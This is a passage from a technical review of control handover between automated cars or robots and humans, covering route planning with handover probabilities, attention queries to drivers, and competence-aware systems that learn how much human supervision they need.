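Step 3 again relies on Zilberstein's condition that people eventually act, which the second-by-second proof didn't need. Suppose that 5 per cent of drivers are unconscious and the rest respond to two alarms with probability 0.68. Averaged over all drivers, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.646, so with retries at 2 minutes each, the planner calculates an expected time of about 3.1 minutes. This calculation wrongly treats each retry as if it came with a new driver. For the one driver in twenty who is unconscious, the wait never ends, even though the car stays in a live state throughout, so the true expected time is infinite.

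### What the proof takes for granted

The proof applies to the roads as the map describes them. If a crew closed a lane last night on a road the map marks as drivable, the car will still enter that road in a state the model classifies as live. Wray and colleagues mention that bad weather can also limit where the car can drive, but their formal map gives each road one label for the whole trip. The planner can find a new route when a label changes, but this helps only with the roads ahead, not the one the car is already on.

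The car also needs to have a place to stop everywhere. Since *parked* is on the list for every junction, the car in the model can wait safely even in a tunnel or at the end of a slip road. A designer could take *parked* off the list where there is nowhere to stop, but then an aborted handover on the way there would lead to a state that isn't live, and step 4 would no longer hold for that road. The planner would have to complete the handover earlier or avoid the place.

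In this model, the human can drive on every road and never takes a wrong turn, even after just looking up from a book. In the example with two alarms, three quarters of the successful handovers went to a distracted driver, and all of them count as live. The formal definition allows a designer to exclude the human from certain places, such as a mountain pass if the driver is a learner, but $\psi$ depends only on the place. To specify that a driver can handle the pass when alert but not when distracted, the designer would have to add the driver's condition to the route planner's state.

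Finally, Wray and colleagues state explicitly that control changes only when the plan requests it, which excludes a driver who grabs the wheel. An unrequested takeover does limited damage to the proof, because the new state has the human in control. Such a state is always live, and the policy already contains an action for it. The planned times will be wrong, but the car can continue from there.

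The opposite case is more dangerous. A driver on the back road might let go of the wheel because they have fallen asleep or think the car is driving. The model rules this out because the plan included no transfer to the car, but on a real road nobody would be driving. The assumption therefore matters most where the car can't take over. To include this case, a designer would have to give each manually driven road a probability that the driver stops driving. If that probability were above zero on any road the trip couldn't avoid, the system would no longer be strong.

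Some more recent models do let people take control uninvited. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future costs of machine control and human control, and accounts for the human's propensity to override. If human control has only a small advantage, the machine keeps control. Above a certain threshold, the human takes over without the machine's agreement, and if the advantage is larger still, both agree to the handover. The override threshold is inversely proportional to the propensity, so a human twice as inclined to override does so at half the advantage. Other systems learn from overrides where people don't trust them to act alone.

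### Ten cities

Wray and colleagues tested the planner on OpenStreetMap data for parts of ten American cities, with 100 trials in each. They compared a human who drives the whole way, a car that has to drive without human help, and the two together. Times are in seconds, and the last column gives the share of time the car drove itself on roads where it could.

| City | States | Human alone | Car alone | Together | Automated when together |
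|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 303 | 128 | didn't arrive | 128 | 13% |
| Baltimore | 315 | 146 | 232 | 154 | 46% |
| Boston | 912 | 136 | didn't arrive | 140 | 95% |
| Chicago | 258 | 99 | didn't arrive | 142 | 85% |
| Denver | 348 | 128 | didn't arrive | 132 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 291 | 120 | didn't arrive | 120 | 42% |
| New York | 960 | 294 | didn't arrive | 313 | 54% |
| Pittsburgh | 198 | 81 | didn't arrive | 89 | 8% |
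| San Francisco | 504 | 151 | 183 | 174 | 80% |
| Seattle | 366 | 111 | 138 | 111 | 0% |

The car alone reached the destination in only three of the ten cities, and it took longer than the human in all three because it had to stay on main roads. The car and human together always arrived, but so did the human alone, who is assumed to be able to drive everywhere. The more interesting results are how much of the driving the car took over and how much time this added. Over the ten cities, the shared trips took 1,503 seconds in total, 7.8 per cent more than the 1,394 seconds the human took alone. Chicago accounts for 43 of the 109 extra seconds. In Boston, the car did nearly all the driving it could, and the trip took four seconds longer.

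The amount of driving the car did is somewhat puzzling. The planner minimises time, the human can drive every road as fast as the car can, and each handover adds a chance of a stop, so no plan can be faster than having the human drive all the way. The model uses the driver's preference for automation only to break ties. This could explain the results for Austin and Los Angeles, where the car did some of the driving without adding time, but not those for Boston or Chicago. However, Wray and colleagues also describe the tie-break as a flat rule: if the driver prefers automation on a road and is currently driving, the car tries to take over. The program probably used something closer to this rule. Ranking the objectives with slack, as in the 2015 planners, would be cleaner because the designer could specify how many extra seconds of travel to accept for more automation.

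The trips are also very short. The human took between 81 seconds and just under five minutes to complete them, which leaves little time for reading. On such a short drive, a single roadside stop could easily add more to the journey time than the whole table suggests, while it would barely matter on a two-hour drive. So the 7.8 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to longer journeys.

More seriously, none of the three comparisons isolates the main idea, letting the chance of a successful handover influence the choice of roads. That would take a fourth planner that shares the driving but assumes every handover works. The difference in time between that planner and the proposed one would show how often cases like the 15.5-minute route occur on real maps. The driver's responses were also simulated, so the trials can check the planning but not the model of the driver.

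### A planner with no memory of the driver

The route planner's state contains only a junction and the actor in control. If a driver sleeps through every alarm at the first turn-off and wakes up at the roadside, the planner still predicts the same response at the next turn-off as it would for any other driver. In the formal version, each handover starts with every possible driver state equally likely, although the example departs from this by using a belief of 0.8. The 2015 planners handled this better because they tracked whether the driver was tired.

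Adding the driver's hidden condition would turn the route problem into a POMDP again, which the two levels were meant to avoid. Recording something the car can observe, such as whether the driver missed the last request, would take less computation. It would at most double the number of states, to 1,920 for New York. The designer could compute a separate $\rho$ for drivers who had missed one, and the planner could then choose routes with fewer handovers for them.

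### Tests with people

Wray and colleagues ran the handover part of the model in real time in their simulator, and control passed from the car to the person, who was reading. They report this as a demonstration and give no response times or success rates. It shows that the calculation is fast enough for use in a car, which was worth checking because POMDPs can be slow to solve, but it doesn't show whether the chosen messages work better than a plain alarm.

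Experiments with people in a full-scale simulator were planned for later. The National Science Foundation had announced that the project, which ran until May 2019, would include an evaluation on two realistic driving simulators. There appears to be no published experiment in which human drivers went through whole trips planned by the complete model.

Experiments on parts of the problem did appear. Zilberstein worked on two simulator studies of how early a driver needs a warning. In the first, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers got control back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) reported in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* that younger drivers needed at least 8 seconds to be as aware of the situation as people who had been driving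 all along, and found that middle-aged drivers were faster. A route planner could use this figure by refusing to schedule a handover where a hazard may follow within 8 seconds. The 2016 model cannot use this figure because it treats all successful handovers alike.

Most research on takeovers has dealt with sudden requests, but a route plan lets the car announce handovers well in advance. *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions*, a 2018 simulator study of such handovers with 24 participants, compared three ways of showing the driver that an automated stretch was coming to an end. It measured usability, comfort and driving quality afterwards.

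*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* comes closest to testing handovers in route planning. Its trust model, which also chooses the route, uses data from 100 people who watched driving videos online. Trust tended to rise when people left the car in control and saw it handle the situation, and to stay the same or fall when they took over.

The researchers then put 22 people in a moving simulator and randomly assigned 11 to each of two routes. Both routes contained an oncoming truck, an obstacle in the lane and a pedestrian crossing the road. The route planned with trust in mind began with the truck and ended with the pedestrian, while the other reversed the order. People on the first route took over less often, trusted the car more on average and gave it better ratings afterwards. Nobody on either route took over for the truck.

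The planner's score was also higher on that route, by a margin unlikely to arise by chance. But the score gives points only when the car, rather than the human, handles an incident, and the simulated car was designed to handle every incident safely. A higher score therefore mostly means that people took over less, which is desirable only if the car really is that reliable. With 11 mostly young people in each group, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

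Even so, the experiment is relevant to the 2016 model. Both groups met the same three incidents in different orders, and the order affected how often people took control. A planner that tracks only the junction and who is driving can't represent this effect, because an early fright doesn't change its predictions of what the driver will do later in the trip.

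## Asking the driver a question when the car is unsure what it sees

A car approaches a junction where a branch half covers a road sign. It can still steer and brake normally, but it can't tell whether the sign is a stop sign. In the models described so far, the driver would have to take the wheel or the car would have to pull over. Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues, in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs* (2022), propose that the car instead ask the driver what the sign is and carry on driving itself. They call this the *perception hand-off problem*.

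When the car asks the driver what it is seeing, the driver only has to make a judgement while the car keeps driving. The driver doesn't have to find the pedals or get used to the steering, and the car's motion doesn't change suddenly. But if the car is approaching a junction, the driver has limited time to answer, and the car still doesn't know whether the driver is paying attention. A wrong answer may also be worse than no answer. If a driver glances up from a book and tells the car that a stop sign is a speed limit sign, the car may drive through the junction without stopping.

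There is some evidence that asking drivers to help the car recognise what it sees works better than asking them to take over. Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023) compared an interface for helping with recognition with one for taking over the controls. When people helped with recognition, they intervened more accurately and found it easier, and the car moved more steadily. However, showing people what the system had recognised could divide their attention and make their interventions worse.

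Pant and colleagues don't specify what the car does with the answer. If the driver doesn't respond before the time runs out, the question disappears and the car has no fallback. Their model has no equivalent of an abort, so it can't be used to show that a system is strong. A designer would have to add an action such as slowing down until the sign is readable.

### Two kinds of question

The car can ask an *environment query*, about something it can't identify, or an *attention query*, about something it has already identified. The driver sees the same kind of question either way. An attention query gets the driver ready, and checks how ready they are, in case an environment query follows.

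The model is a POMDP whose state has two parts, the driver's level of attention and a counter for the question on display. The counter is 0 when no question is displayed. It runs from 1 to $D$ during an attention query and from −1 to −$D$ during an environment query, then returns to 0 when the driver answers or the time runs out. With two levels of attention and a four-second deadline split into three steps, there are only 14 states. Attention is the only hidden part, since the car keeps a record of what it has asked and when.

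At each step the car observes a correct answer, an incorrect answer or no answer, though a designer could add readings from a camera. Judging answers correct or incorrect is reasonable for attention queries, but the car can't do this for an environment query, which it asks because it is unsure of the answer. On a real road, it would at first observe only how quickly the driver replied.

The rewards favour quick, correct answers to the questions that matter:

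| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car asks an attention query | −0.01 |
| The driver answers an attention query correctly | +0.01 |
| The driver answers an environment query correctly at step $i$ | $0.95^{\,i}$ |
| The driver answers an environment query incorrectly | −2 |

The last value is printed with what is presumably the wrong sign, which would make it a reward for mistakes. A correct answer to an attention query cancels the penalty for asking it, so little discourages the planner from making these queries.

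Two assumptions keep the problem small. An environment query always replaces an attention query that is still on display, and the car needs help at random, with the same probability $p$ at every step. The planner can then average over the questions it doesn't control. If $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $a$ is the planner's choice between an attention query and no query, the probabilities it plans with are

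$$T_p(s'\mid s,a,o)=p\,T(s'\mid s,\text{environment query},o)+(1-p)\,T(s'\mid s,a,o).$$

The observation $o$ appears in $T$ because an answer resets the counter.

Pant and colleagues solve this with value iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, and then choose actions using the car's belief about the driver. This is fast and gives a policy that people can read. But the description suggests that the planner calculates its values as if the driver's attention were known. If so, those values include no benefit from learning whether the driver is attentive, and the planner would choose attention queries for their effect on the driver, not for the information they provide.

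### How one question does two jobs

*Active information gathering* means acting to learn something hidden. Pant and colleagues take the idea from earlier work in which an automated car acts to find out whether the driver of a nearby car is attentive. That work treated attention as fixed, but here the car's question can change how attentive its own driver is.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the car can also slow to a crawl and treat the sign as a stop sign, for a penalty of 2 points. Relying on the driver carries no penalty if the answer is right and a penalty of 10 points if it is wrong or missing. An attentive driver identifies the sign correctly 95 per cent of the time and a distracted one 60 per cent. The car assigns a probability of 0.5 to the driver being attentive and 0.5 to the driver being distracted. The average penalty for relying on the driver is therefore 10 × (0.5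 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2.25 points, so the car should slow down, which has a smaller penalty.

Now suppose it has time to ask about an easier sign first, at a cost of 0.1.

1. The question makes a distracted driver attentive with probability 0.4. The probability that the driver is attentive rises from 0.5 to 0.7.
2. An attentive driver answers promptly and correctly with probability 0.9, and a distracted one with probability 0.3.
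3. After a prompt, correct answer, the probability that the driver is attentive is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09) = 0.875. Relying on them for the hidden sign now costs 0.94, so the car should ask.
4. Otherwise the probability is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.21) = 0.25. Relying on the driver would cost 3.13, so the car should slow down.

The easy question has changed the best next action in 72 per cent of cases. The table separates its effect on the driver from the information in the answer:

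| What the car does first | What it does next | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Slows down | 2.00 |
| Checks a camera as informative as the answer | Asks about the hidden sign if the reading is "attentive", otherwise slows down | 1.63 |
| Asks the easy question and ignores the answer | Asks about the hidden sign | 1.65 |
| Asks the easy question and uses the answer | Asks about the hidden sign after a prompt, correct answer, otherwise slows down | 1.34 |

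A camera or eye tracker only observes, so it can't make the driver more attentive, but it works continuously and doesn't interrupt anyone. A question can reveal what a camera may miss, such as a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about work, although a driver who doesn't answer may just be tired of being asked. Pant and colleagues didn't track gaze in their experiment, so they couldn't compare the two methods.

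### Thirty-nine people and a web game

They had planned for people in a laboratory, but because of COVID-19 they ran a ten-minute browser game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 56 people who took part, 39 gave usable data. (The statistical tests imply 40, and so does one passage in the longer technical report.)

Players looked down on a car driving along a straight one-way road. They couldn't steer. A new object appeared every ten seconds, and for some objects players had four seconds to press the key for the right label. For half of the game they also had to solve arithmetic problems such as 67 − 59, with five seconds for each. This distracting task switched on or off every 150 seconds.

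The objects came in sets of three, with an environment query on the third. An attention query came 10 seconds earlier, 20 seconds earlier or not at all, with equal probability. Every player experienced all these conditions, with and without the sums.

The sums did distract people. They raised the average response time from 1,807 to 2,171 milliseconds and lowered the share of correct answers from 96.6 to 89.4 per cent. The longer report by Pant and colleagues gives these response times for environment queries:

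| Condition | After an attention query | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sums on, attention query 10 seconds earlier | 2,018 ms | 2,172 ms |
| Sums on and off combined, 10 seconds earlier | 1,937 ms | 1,926 ms |
| Sums on and off combined, 20 seconds earlier | 2,001 ms | 1,922 ms |

Only the difference in the top row, 154 milliseconds or 7 per cent, is statistically significant. The test result implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 250 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about four metres in 154 milliseconds. The conference paper describes this as a large effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the spread between people) of 0.67, but the report gives 0.27, a small effect. The means and standard deviations are consistent with the smaller figure.

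Attention queries had no detectable effect on whether people answered correctly. When people were doing sums, a query 20 seconds earlier had no significant effect on response time either.

The middle row counts slightly against the idea. Distracted players were 154 milliseconds faster after an attention query, but players overall were no faster, so undistracted players must have been slower. The slowdown would be roughly 180 milliseconds if both halves of the game count equally. Pant and colleagues report no significant effect when players had no sums to do, so this may be noise, but it is a reason not to question a driver who is already watching the road.

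How quickly the benefit fades matters more. If a question helps for ten seconds but not for twenty, a car that can't predict when it will need help would have to ask one about every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. Attention queries make more sense where the car can predict difficulty, for example if its map shows a junction with overgrown signs.

### Testing a policy on its own model

Pant and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities with the Baum-Welch algorithm, which adjusts them step by step to make the recorded questions and answers as likely as possible. When choosing the starting values, they assumed that a query tends to raise the driver's attention.

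They fitted the model to part of the data and checked it on a smaller part. Both parts came from the same group of players, and the paper doesn't say whether the smaller part was kept out of the fitting or whether it came from different players. The check therefore shows little about how well the model would predict a new driver.

The comparison also used a weak baseline of ten models with random probabilities. With three steps per question, the recorded data were 11 times as likely under the fitted model as under the average of the ten, and 4.6 times as likely as under the best of them. A model with only one level of attention would have been a better baseline, because outperforming it would show that the hidden state is needed.

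Pant and colleagues then tested the policy on simulated drivers generated by the fitted model, in 100 runs of 100 steps. The rival policies asked no attention queries, asked at random half the time, or asked whenever the belief that the driver was inattentive was sufficiently high. (The paper gives that last threshold as 0.1 in the text and 0.5 in the formula.) The table shows means and standard deviations across runs:

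| Policy | Correct answers to environment queries | Steps to respond | Attention queries per environment query | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 98.2% ± 2.8 | 1.56 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 15.52 ± 5.27 |
| No attention queries | 92.8% ± 3.9 | 1.57 ± 0.07 | 0 | 11.29 ± 5.55 |
| Random | 95.4% ± 3.1 | 1.55 ± 0.04 | 1.48 ± 0.14 | 11.78 ± 6.42 |
| Belief above a threshold | 95.9% ± 2.8 | 1.54 ± 0.03 | 2.90 ± 0.11 | 13.83 ± 4.39 |

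The learned policy raises the share of correct answers by 5.4 percentage points, and with 100 runs this is unlikely to be due to chance. But the real players got faster and no more accurate after attention queries, while the simulated drivers get more accurate and only about 13 milliseconds (0.01 of a step) faster. Pant and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve in the experiment because it allowed at most one attention query every ten seconds, whereas the simulated car can ask much more often. That may be right, but the experiment did not confirm the predicted 5.4-point gain.

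The simulated car also needs help often. The report's robustness test starts from a policy planned for $p=0.3$, a 30 per cent chance of needing help at each idle step of 1.33 seconds. At that rate, almost any attention query is useful because a real question soon follows it. The policy's reward falls only gently when the true probability is between 0.1 and 0.5, but even 0.1 means a question about every 15 seconds. On a road where the car needs help once an hour, nearly every attention query would be wasted.

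Pant and colleagues planned a second web experiment in which the learned policy and its rivals would question real people.

### Do the questions distract or annoy?

In an online survey by Pant and colleagues, 45 of 56 people said they would like their car to ask non-critical questions if this helped them respond faster and more accurately in a critical situation. The wording assumes this benefit, and agreeing in a survey is easier than answering questions throughout a long drive. The longer report acknowledges that the model leaves out *alarm fatigue*, people's tendency to stop responding to a system that interrupts them too often.

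In *Boring but Demanding* (2023), Mishler and Chen tested questions over a longer period. Their 117 participants watched a 45-minute video of a partially automated drive and pressed a key whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. Of the 1,350 oncoming vehicles, 68 did so. One group heard eight general knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour. A control group heard no questions.

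The group asked general knowledge questions caught 98.0 per cent of the hazards, compared with 94.5 per cent in each of the other groups. The groups didn't differ significantly in response time, reported workload or reported frustration. So eight questions in 45 minutes didn't noticeably annoy people, but the questions about the road didn't help them. Mishler and Chen suggest that looking for a speed limit sign competes with watching for hazards, and that this cancels out the benefit of being more engaged.

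NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* describes a 2025 driving simulator study by Bai and Feng in which 24 people completed six drives and had to take over from the car at some point in each. They took over best when the car had been asking them about the road, for example whether the vehicle behind was at a safe distance. They also did better when it had asked about breakfast than when it had asked nothing.

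The two results may be compatible. Mishler and Chen's participants had nothing to do but watch the road, so a question about a sign took their eyes off the oncoming traffic. Bai and Feng's drivers could look at their phones, and a question about the road gave them a reason to look up. Bai and Feng also asked questions much more often, about one a minute according to Bai's summary, *driving engagement in partially automated driving*. Some participants said the driving questions made them feel more alert and in control, and some preferred the small talk because it kept them awake or entertained.

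Bai and Feng then repeated the experiment with 24 other people, who could earn money by solving anagrams on their phones during the drive. Takeovers got worse in every condition, and the questions made almost no difference. This is a serious problem for attention queries, because deeply absorbed drivers most need their attention brought back to the road. Pant and colleagues did see a benefit when drivers were doing sums, but the sums may have been less absorbing than paid anagrams.

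A question can be informative even if it fails to rouse the driver. In the example with the hidden sign, suppose a distracted driver always stays distracted. Asking the easy question first then has an expected penalty of 1.73 points, still less than the 2 points for slowing down at once, because the car can avoid relying on a driver who doesn't answer. A camera would provide the same information without interrupting the driver.

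In all of these experiments on partial automation, the driver is supposed to supervise the car. A Level 3 driver is allowed to read, and a question every minute would take away much of the benefit of being driven.

### Whether the help will be any good

More recent research on robots considers how useful the human's answer is likely to be. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) study a robot that explores tunnels while a remote operator supervises it. When the robot gets stuck, the operator can give it a point to head for. Jiang and colleagues note that operators' help varies in quality and can do harm, but many earlier methods decide when to ask based mainly on the robot's own difficulties.

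Their model is also a POMDP, with two actions: carry on or ask for help. The hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help would improve matters. A neural network replaces the explicit belief calculation. It takes as input the last 100 steps of the robot's movement, progress, surroundings and past requests, and learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. The training data came from 134 simulated missions, with extra interventions generated by a model of novice and expert operators based on 27 real people.

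The reward favours asking quite strongly. The robot earns 1 point for a step in which it explores new ground alone, but at least 6 for any measurable progress after an intervention. If it asks, gets no help and moves on anyway, it loses a point. Even so, Jiang and colleagues report that the learned policy reduced unnecessary requests and made exploration more efficient, in tests that included a study with people and a physical robot. Novices received more support, and experts did no worse.

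The robot asks only when it might use the help, so it has no equivalent of an attention query. But a record like the robot's, of how past interventions turned out, would be useful in a car. A sign that is unreadable at 80 metres is often clear at 10, so the car could check the driver's answer a few seconds later and learn how much to rely on that driver next time.

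## Systems that learn how much supervision they need

A car can learn about its own limits from the way its driver reacts to it. The 2016 route planner instead uses a fixed capability function, which is a list of where the car can act that a designer has to write before the first trip. If the designer is too cautious, the driver does work the car could have done. If testing overestimated the car's abilities, the list lets the car drive where it shouldn't.

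*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) proposes a *competence-aware system*, a planner that starts with tight restrictions and loosens them as it learns what the human will accept.

### Choosing an action and a level of autonomy

For each action, the planner also chooses how closely the human is involved. There are four levels:

| Level of autonomy | What the human does | Feedback the machine can get |
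|---|---|---|
| None | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Answers a request before the machine acts | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches, ready to take over | Override or no feedback |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

These levels differ from the SAE levels, which describe what a driving system is designed to do. A competence-aware car could request approval before overtaking and then drive the next kilometre unsupervised.

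*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a longer journal version, uses the example of a car stuck behind a parked truck. To pass, the car must drive in the oncoming lane, which it can't see properly from behind the truck. It can stop and wait, edge out for a better view, or go.

An *autonomy profile*, written $\kappa$, lists the levels of autonomy the car may use for each action in each situation. Some limits are permanent, such as a law against automated driving in a school zone. Others are tentative, and the car can ask to have them lifted. In the 2020 simulation of the overtaking problem, a car in its own lane could at first only ask for approval or let the driver drive. Once it was in the oncoming lane, where waiting for an answer would be dangerous, it could act under supervision or let the driver drive.

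Basich and colleagues recommend the tightest limits where failure would do the most harm. Very tight limits may rule out the best plan, but having no limits makes planning slower and lets the car try things it shouldn't.

### How the driver's reactions enter the plan

The planning problem is a stochastic shortest path problem with the levels added. A state consists of the situation and the level of the last action, which matters because a driver who was already watching may react differently from one who wasn't. An action consists of a manoeuvre and the level at which to perform it.

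Let $T$ give the probabilities of what happens when the car performs the manoeuvre, and $T_H$ what happens when the human does. The level determines how they combine:

| Level | Probability of reaching situation $s'$ from $s$ |
|---|---|
| None | $T_H(s,a,s')$ |
| Verified | $\Pr(\text{approval})\,T(s,a,s')$, plus $\Pr(\text{disapproval})$ if $s'=s$ |
| Supervised | $\Pr(\text{no feedback})\,T(s,a,s')+\Pr(\text{override})\,T_H(s,a,s')$ |
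| Unsupervised | $T(s,a,s')$ |

A refusal leaves the car where it was, and after an override the human finishes the manoeuvre. The car starts without the feedback probabilities or $T_H$ and estimates both from experience.

The cost of an action has three parts: $C$ for the manoeuvre itself, $\mu$ for operating at that level (such as the time it takes to reach a remote operator), and $C_H$ for the human's effort. In the simplest version, the planner adds them up. If $T_l$ is the relevant row of the table and $V$ the expected cost from the next state onwards, the expected cost of manoeuvre $a$ at level $l$ is

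$$q(s,a,l)=C(s,a)+\mu(s,a,l)+C_H(s,a,l)+\sum_{s'}T_l(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

The formula omits the previous level for brevity. The verified level is inefficient with a driver who often refuses, because after each refusal the car has asked a question and made no progress.

*Competence* is the level with the lowest value of $q$ when the planner knows the human's true feedback probabilities:

$$\chi(s,a)=\arg\min_{l}\,q(s,a,l).$$

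Competence in this unusual sense describes the car and driver together, so the same car can be more competent with one driver than with another. Basich and colleagues accept this consequence and write that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be".

The model needs a level at which the human can always finish the job. The journal version gives a counterexample in which the machine has to ask before every action and the human always says no, so no policy reaches the goal and the expected cost is infinite. Manual control prevents this, but only because control passes instantly in the model. Basich and colleagues leave the seconds a handover takes to separate work such as the 2016 model. The omission matters a good deal for a car in the oncoming lane, where the plan relies on a driver who can take over at once.

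### From asking to driving alone

Here is a learning cycle with invented numbers. The car is behind the truck and wants to edge out. To keep things simple, the costs include only the driver's trouble:

- Doing the manoeuvre by hand costs 10.
- Answering a request costs 4, and a refusal adds 10 because the driver then does the manoeuvre.
- Watching costs 2, and an override adds 30 because the driver has to correct the car halfway.
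- Letting the car act unsupervised costs nothing, unless the driver has to break in without having watched, which costs 100.

(The last possibility exists only in the journal version.)

The car starts with an assumed count of one approval and one refusal, so after $n$ approvals in a row it estimates the probability of a refusal as $1/(n+2)$. It uses the same probability for an override, and counts each supervised pass without an override as another approval.

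| Approvals in a row | Predicted refusal or override | None | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | **9.00** | 17.00 | 50.00 |
| 4 | 16.7% | 10 | **5.67** | 7.00 | 16.67 |
| 9 | 9.1% | 10 | 4.91 | **4.73** | 9.09 |
| 34 | 2.8% | 10 | 4.28 | 2.83 | **2.78** |

At first, the car's best option is to ask the driver for approval. After nine approvals, acting under supervision becomes slightly better, but the car's profile doesn't allow it yet. The car asks the driver whether it may do this manoeuvre under supervision in future, and adds that level to its profile if the driver agrees. Basich and colleagues call this *gated exploration*. After another 25 passes without an override, the car asks for permission to act unsupervised.

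In the actual method, the system picks a neighbouring level at random, with lower-cost levels more likely, and asks for permission if the level is new. It may therefore propose a change somewhat before or after the costs cross.

A single override can undo much of this. If the driver overrides the car on the tenth pass, the predicted override rate rises from 9 to 17 per cent and asking becomes the better choice again. The car then needs nine more approvals before supervision is worthwhile.

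The result also depends on the penalties the designer has chosen. If an override added 12 instead of 30, supervision would carry a lower penalty than asking even on the first pass, before the driver had approved anything, and the driver's permission would be the only safeguard.

### What the system converges to

A system is *level-optimal* if it always acts at its competence. Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system becomes level-optimal in the limit, whatever it predicted about the human at first. The proof makes four main assumptions:

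1. The human is consistent, so identical requests get the same response apart from a small rate of error.
2. The probabilities of the human's responses depend only on the present state and action, and don't change over time.
3. Every combination of state and action keeps recurring.
4. A chain of neighbouring levels, all acceptable to the human, leads from the initial profile to the best level.

With enough feedback, the estimated probabilities get close enough to the true ones that more feedback is not expected to change the choice of level. Gated exploration always has some chance of moving to a neighbouring level, so the system eventually tries the best one. The journal version adds that a system that starts with only levels the human would allow will never use one the human would not allow, because every new level requires permission.

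A driver's ordinary preferences can violate the fourth condition. A driver might be happy to let the car pass parked vans unsupervised but refuse to supervise it. The car can't move from verified to unsupervised autonomy without going through supervised autonomy, so it keeps asking for approval.

The second condition is doubtful for anyone with a new car, since people's trust changes as they watch it drive. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this and expect feedback to settle as long as the car's abilities stay fixed, but a software update can change those abilities.

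The consistency of human feedback affects what the system converges to more than whether it converges. Suppose a robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell push doors from pull doors. Its human supervisor approves every push door and refuses every pull door. The supervisor is consistent, but the answers look random to the robot. Basich and colleagues point out that the robot still converges, possibly to a low level of competence, such as having a person open every door.

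### Simulated deliveries and overtaking

To test the method, Basich and colleagues simulated a delivery robot on a campus with crossings and doors. Away from obstacles, it could act unsupervised from the start. At obstacles, it had to ask or let a human act. The table shows the percentage of actions at each level when the robot repeated the same delivery:

| Level of autonomy | First delivery | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
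|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Verified | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupervised | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

The robot eventually did most things alone and left the rest entirely to a person. By delivery 150, it was level-optimal in nearly all the states it could still reach. When the start and destination varied, it reached about 95 per cent of all states by delivery 150 and nearly 100 per cent by delivery 450. It needed about 275 feedback signals for the fixed delivery and 375 for the varied ones, mostly early on.

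In the overtaking simulation, the car reached almost 90 per cent with fewer than 60 signals and eventually passed the obstacle without any supervision. Basich and colleagues deliberately limited how far the car could generalise. It could apply what it learned to other roads, but approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not change its predictions for other distances.

The car had rarely or never been in the remaining tenth of the states. It normally keeps its initial restrictions there, so incomplete learning mainly means more effort for the driver.

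All these tests used a simulated human and compared the system only with its own earlier performance. A useful baseline would have been a robot that never learned, or one that stopped asking after a fixed number of approvals. Level-optimality measures agreement with the simulated human, so a score of 100 per cent doesn't mean every manoeuvre was safe.

### Finding out what the human is looking at

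The robot that can't tell push doors from pull doors needs another feature in its model, and *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to find one. The robot's sensors may already detect how a door opens, even if the planner's model leaves this out to limit the number of states. Human feedback that appears random is a sign that the model is missing something the human uses to decide.

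The method works as follows:

1. Find a state in which, for at least one action, the system can't predict any feedback signal with enough confidence. The system must have encountered that combination at least 30 times.
2. Calculate how strongly each unused feature correlates with the feedback there.
3. Add the most promising feature to the feedback model and train the model again on three quarters of the data.
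4. Keep the feature if predictions on the remaining quarter improve by a set amount and no other state becomes unpredictable.

Suppose the human has approved half of the requests to open a closed door and refused the other half, so the robot can't tell which answer to expect next. If every approval was for a light door and every refusal for a heavy one, the robot can predict the answer reliably once it also considers door size. It can then open light doors alone and get help with heavy ones.

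(The confidence setting is misprinted. As written, a state would qualify only if each of the four signals had a probability of at most 5 per cent, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 1. The intended threshold was presumably 95 per cent confidence.)

In the campus simulation, the robot started with information only about the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open or closed. The simulated human also considered visibility at crossings, the size of doors and how they opened, and gave a random response 5 per cent of the time. Basich and colleagues also included decoys, such as door colour, which in one building corresponded exactly to door size.

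This time, the experiment compared the improved system with the standard competence-aware system, which had the same starting features. On varied deliveries, the improved system reached nearly 100 per cent level-optimality, while the standard one gained only a few percentage points. On a fixed delivery, the standard system stayed below 40 per cent in the states it had visited, more than 40 points behind the improved one. The standard system also kept requesting help at the same rate, and its actual costs stayed well above its predictions.

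On the fixed delivery, the improved system never learned that visibility mattered, because it only used one crossing and had no others to compare it with. A commuter's car could have the same trouble on a route with only one difficult junction.

The list of candidate features included all the ones that mattered, which favours the method. Scoring features one at a time can also miss a pair that matters only in combination. For example, a robot must push a north-opening door when travelling north and pull it when travelling south, so a robot that can only push can get through only when travelling north. If the robot does not yet use the door's opening direction or its own direction of travel, each may show no correlation with approval on its own, though together they explain it completely.

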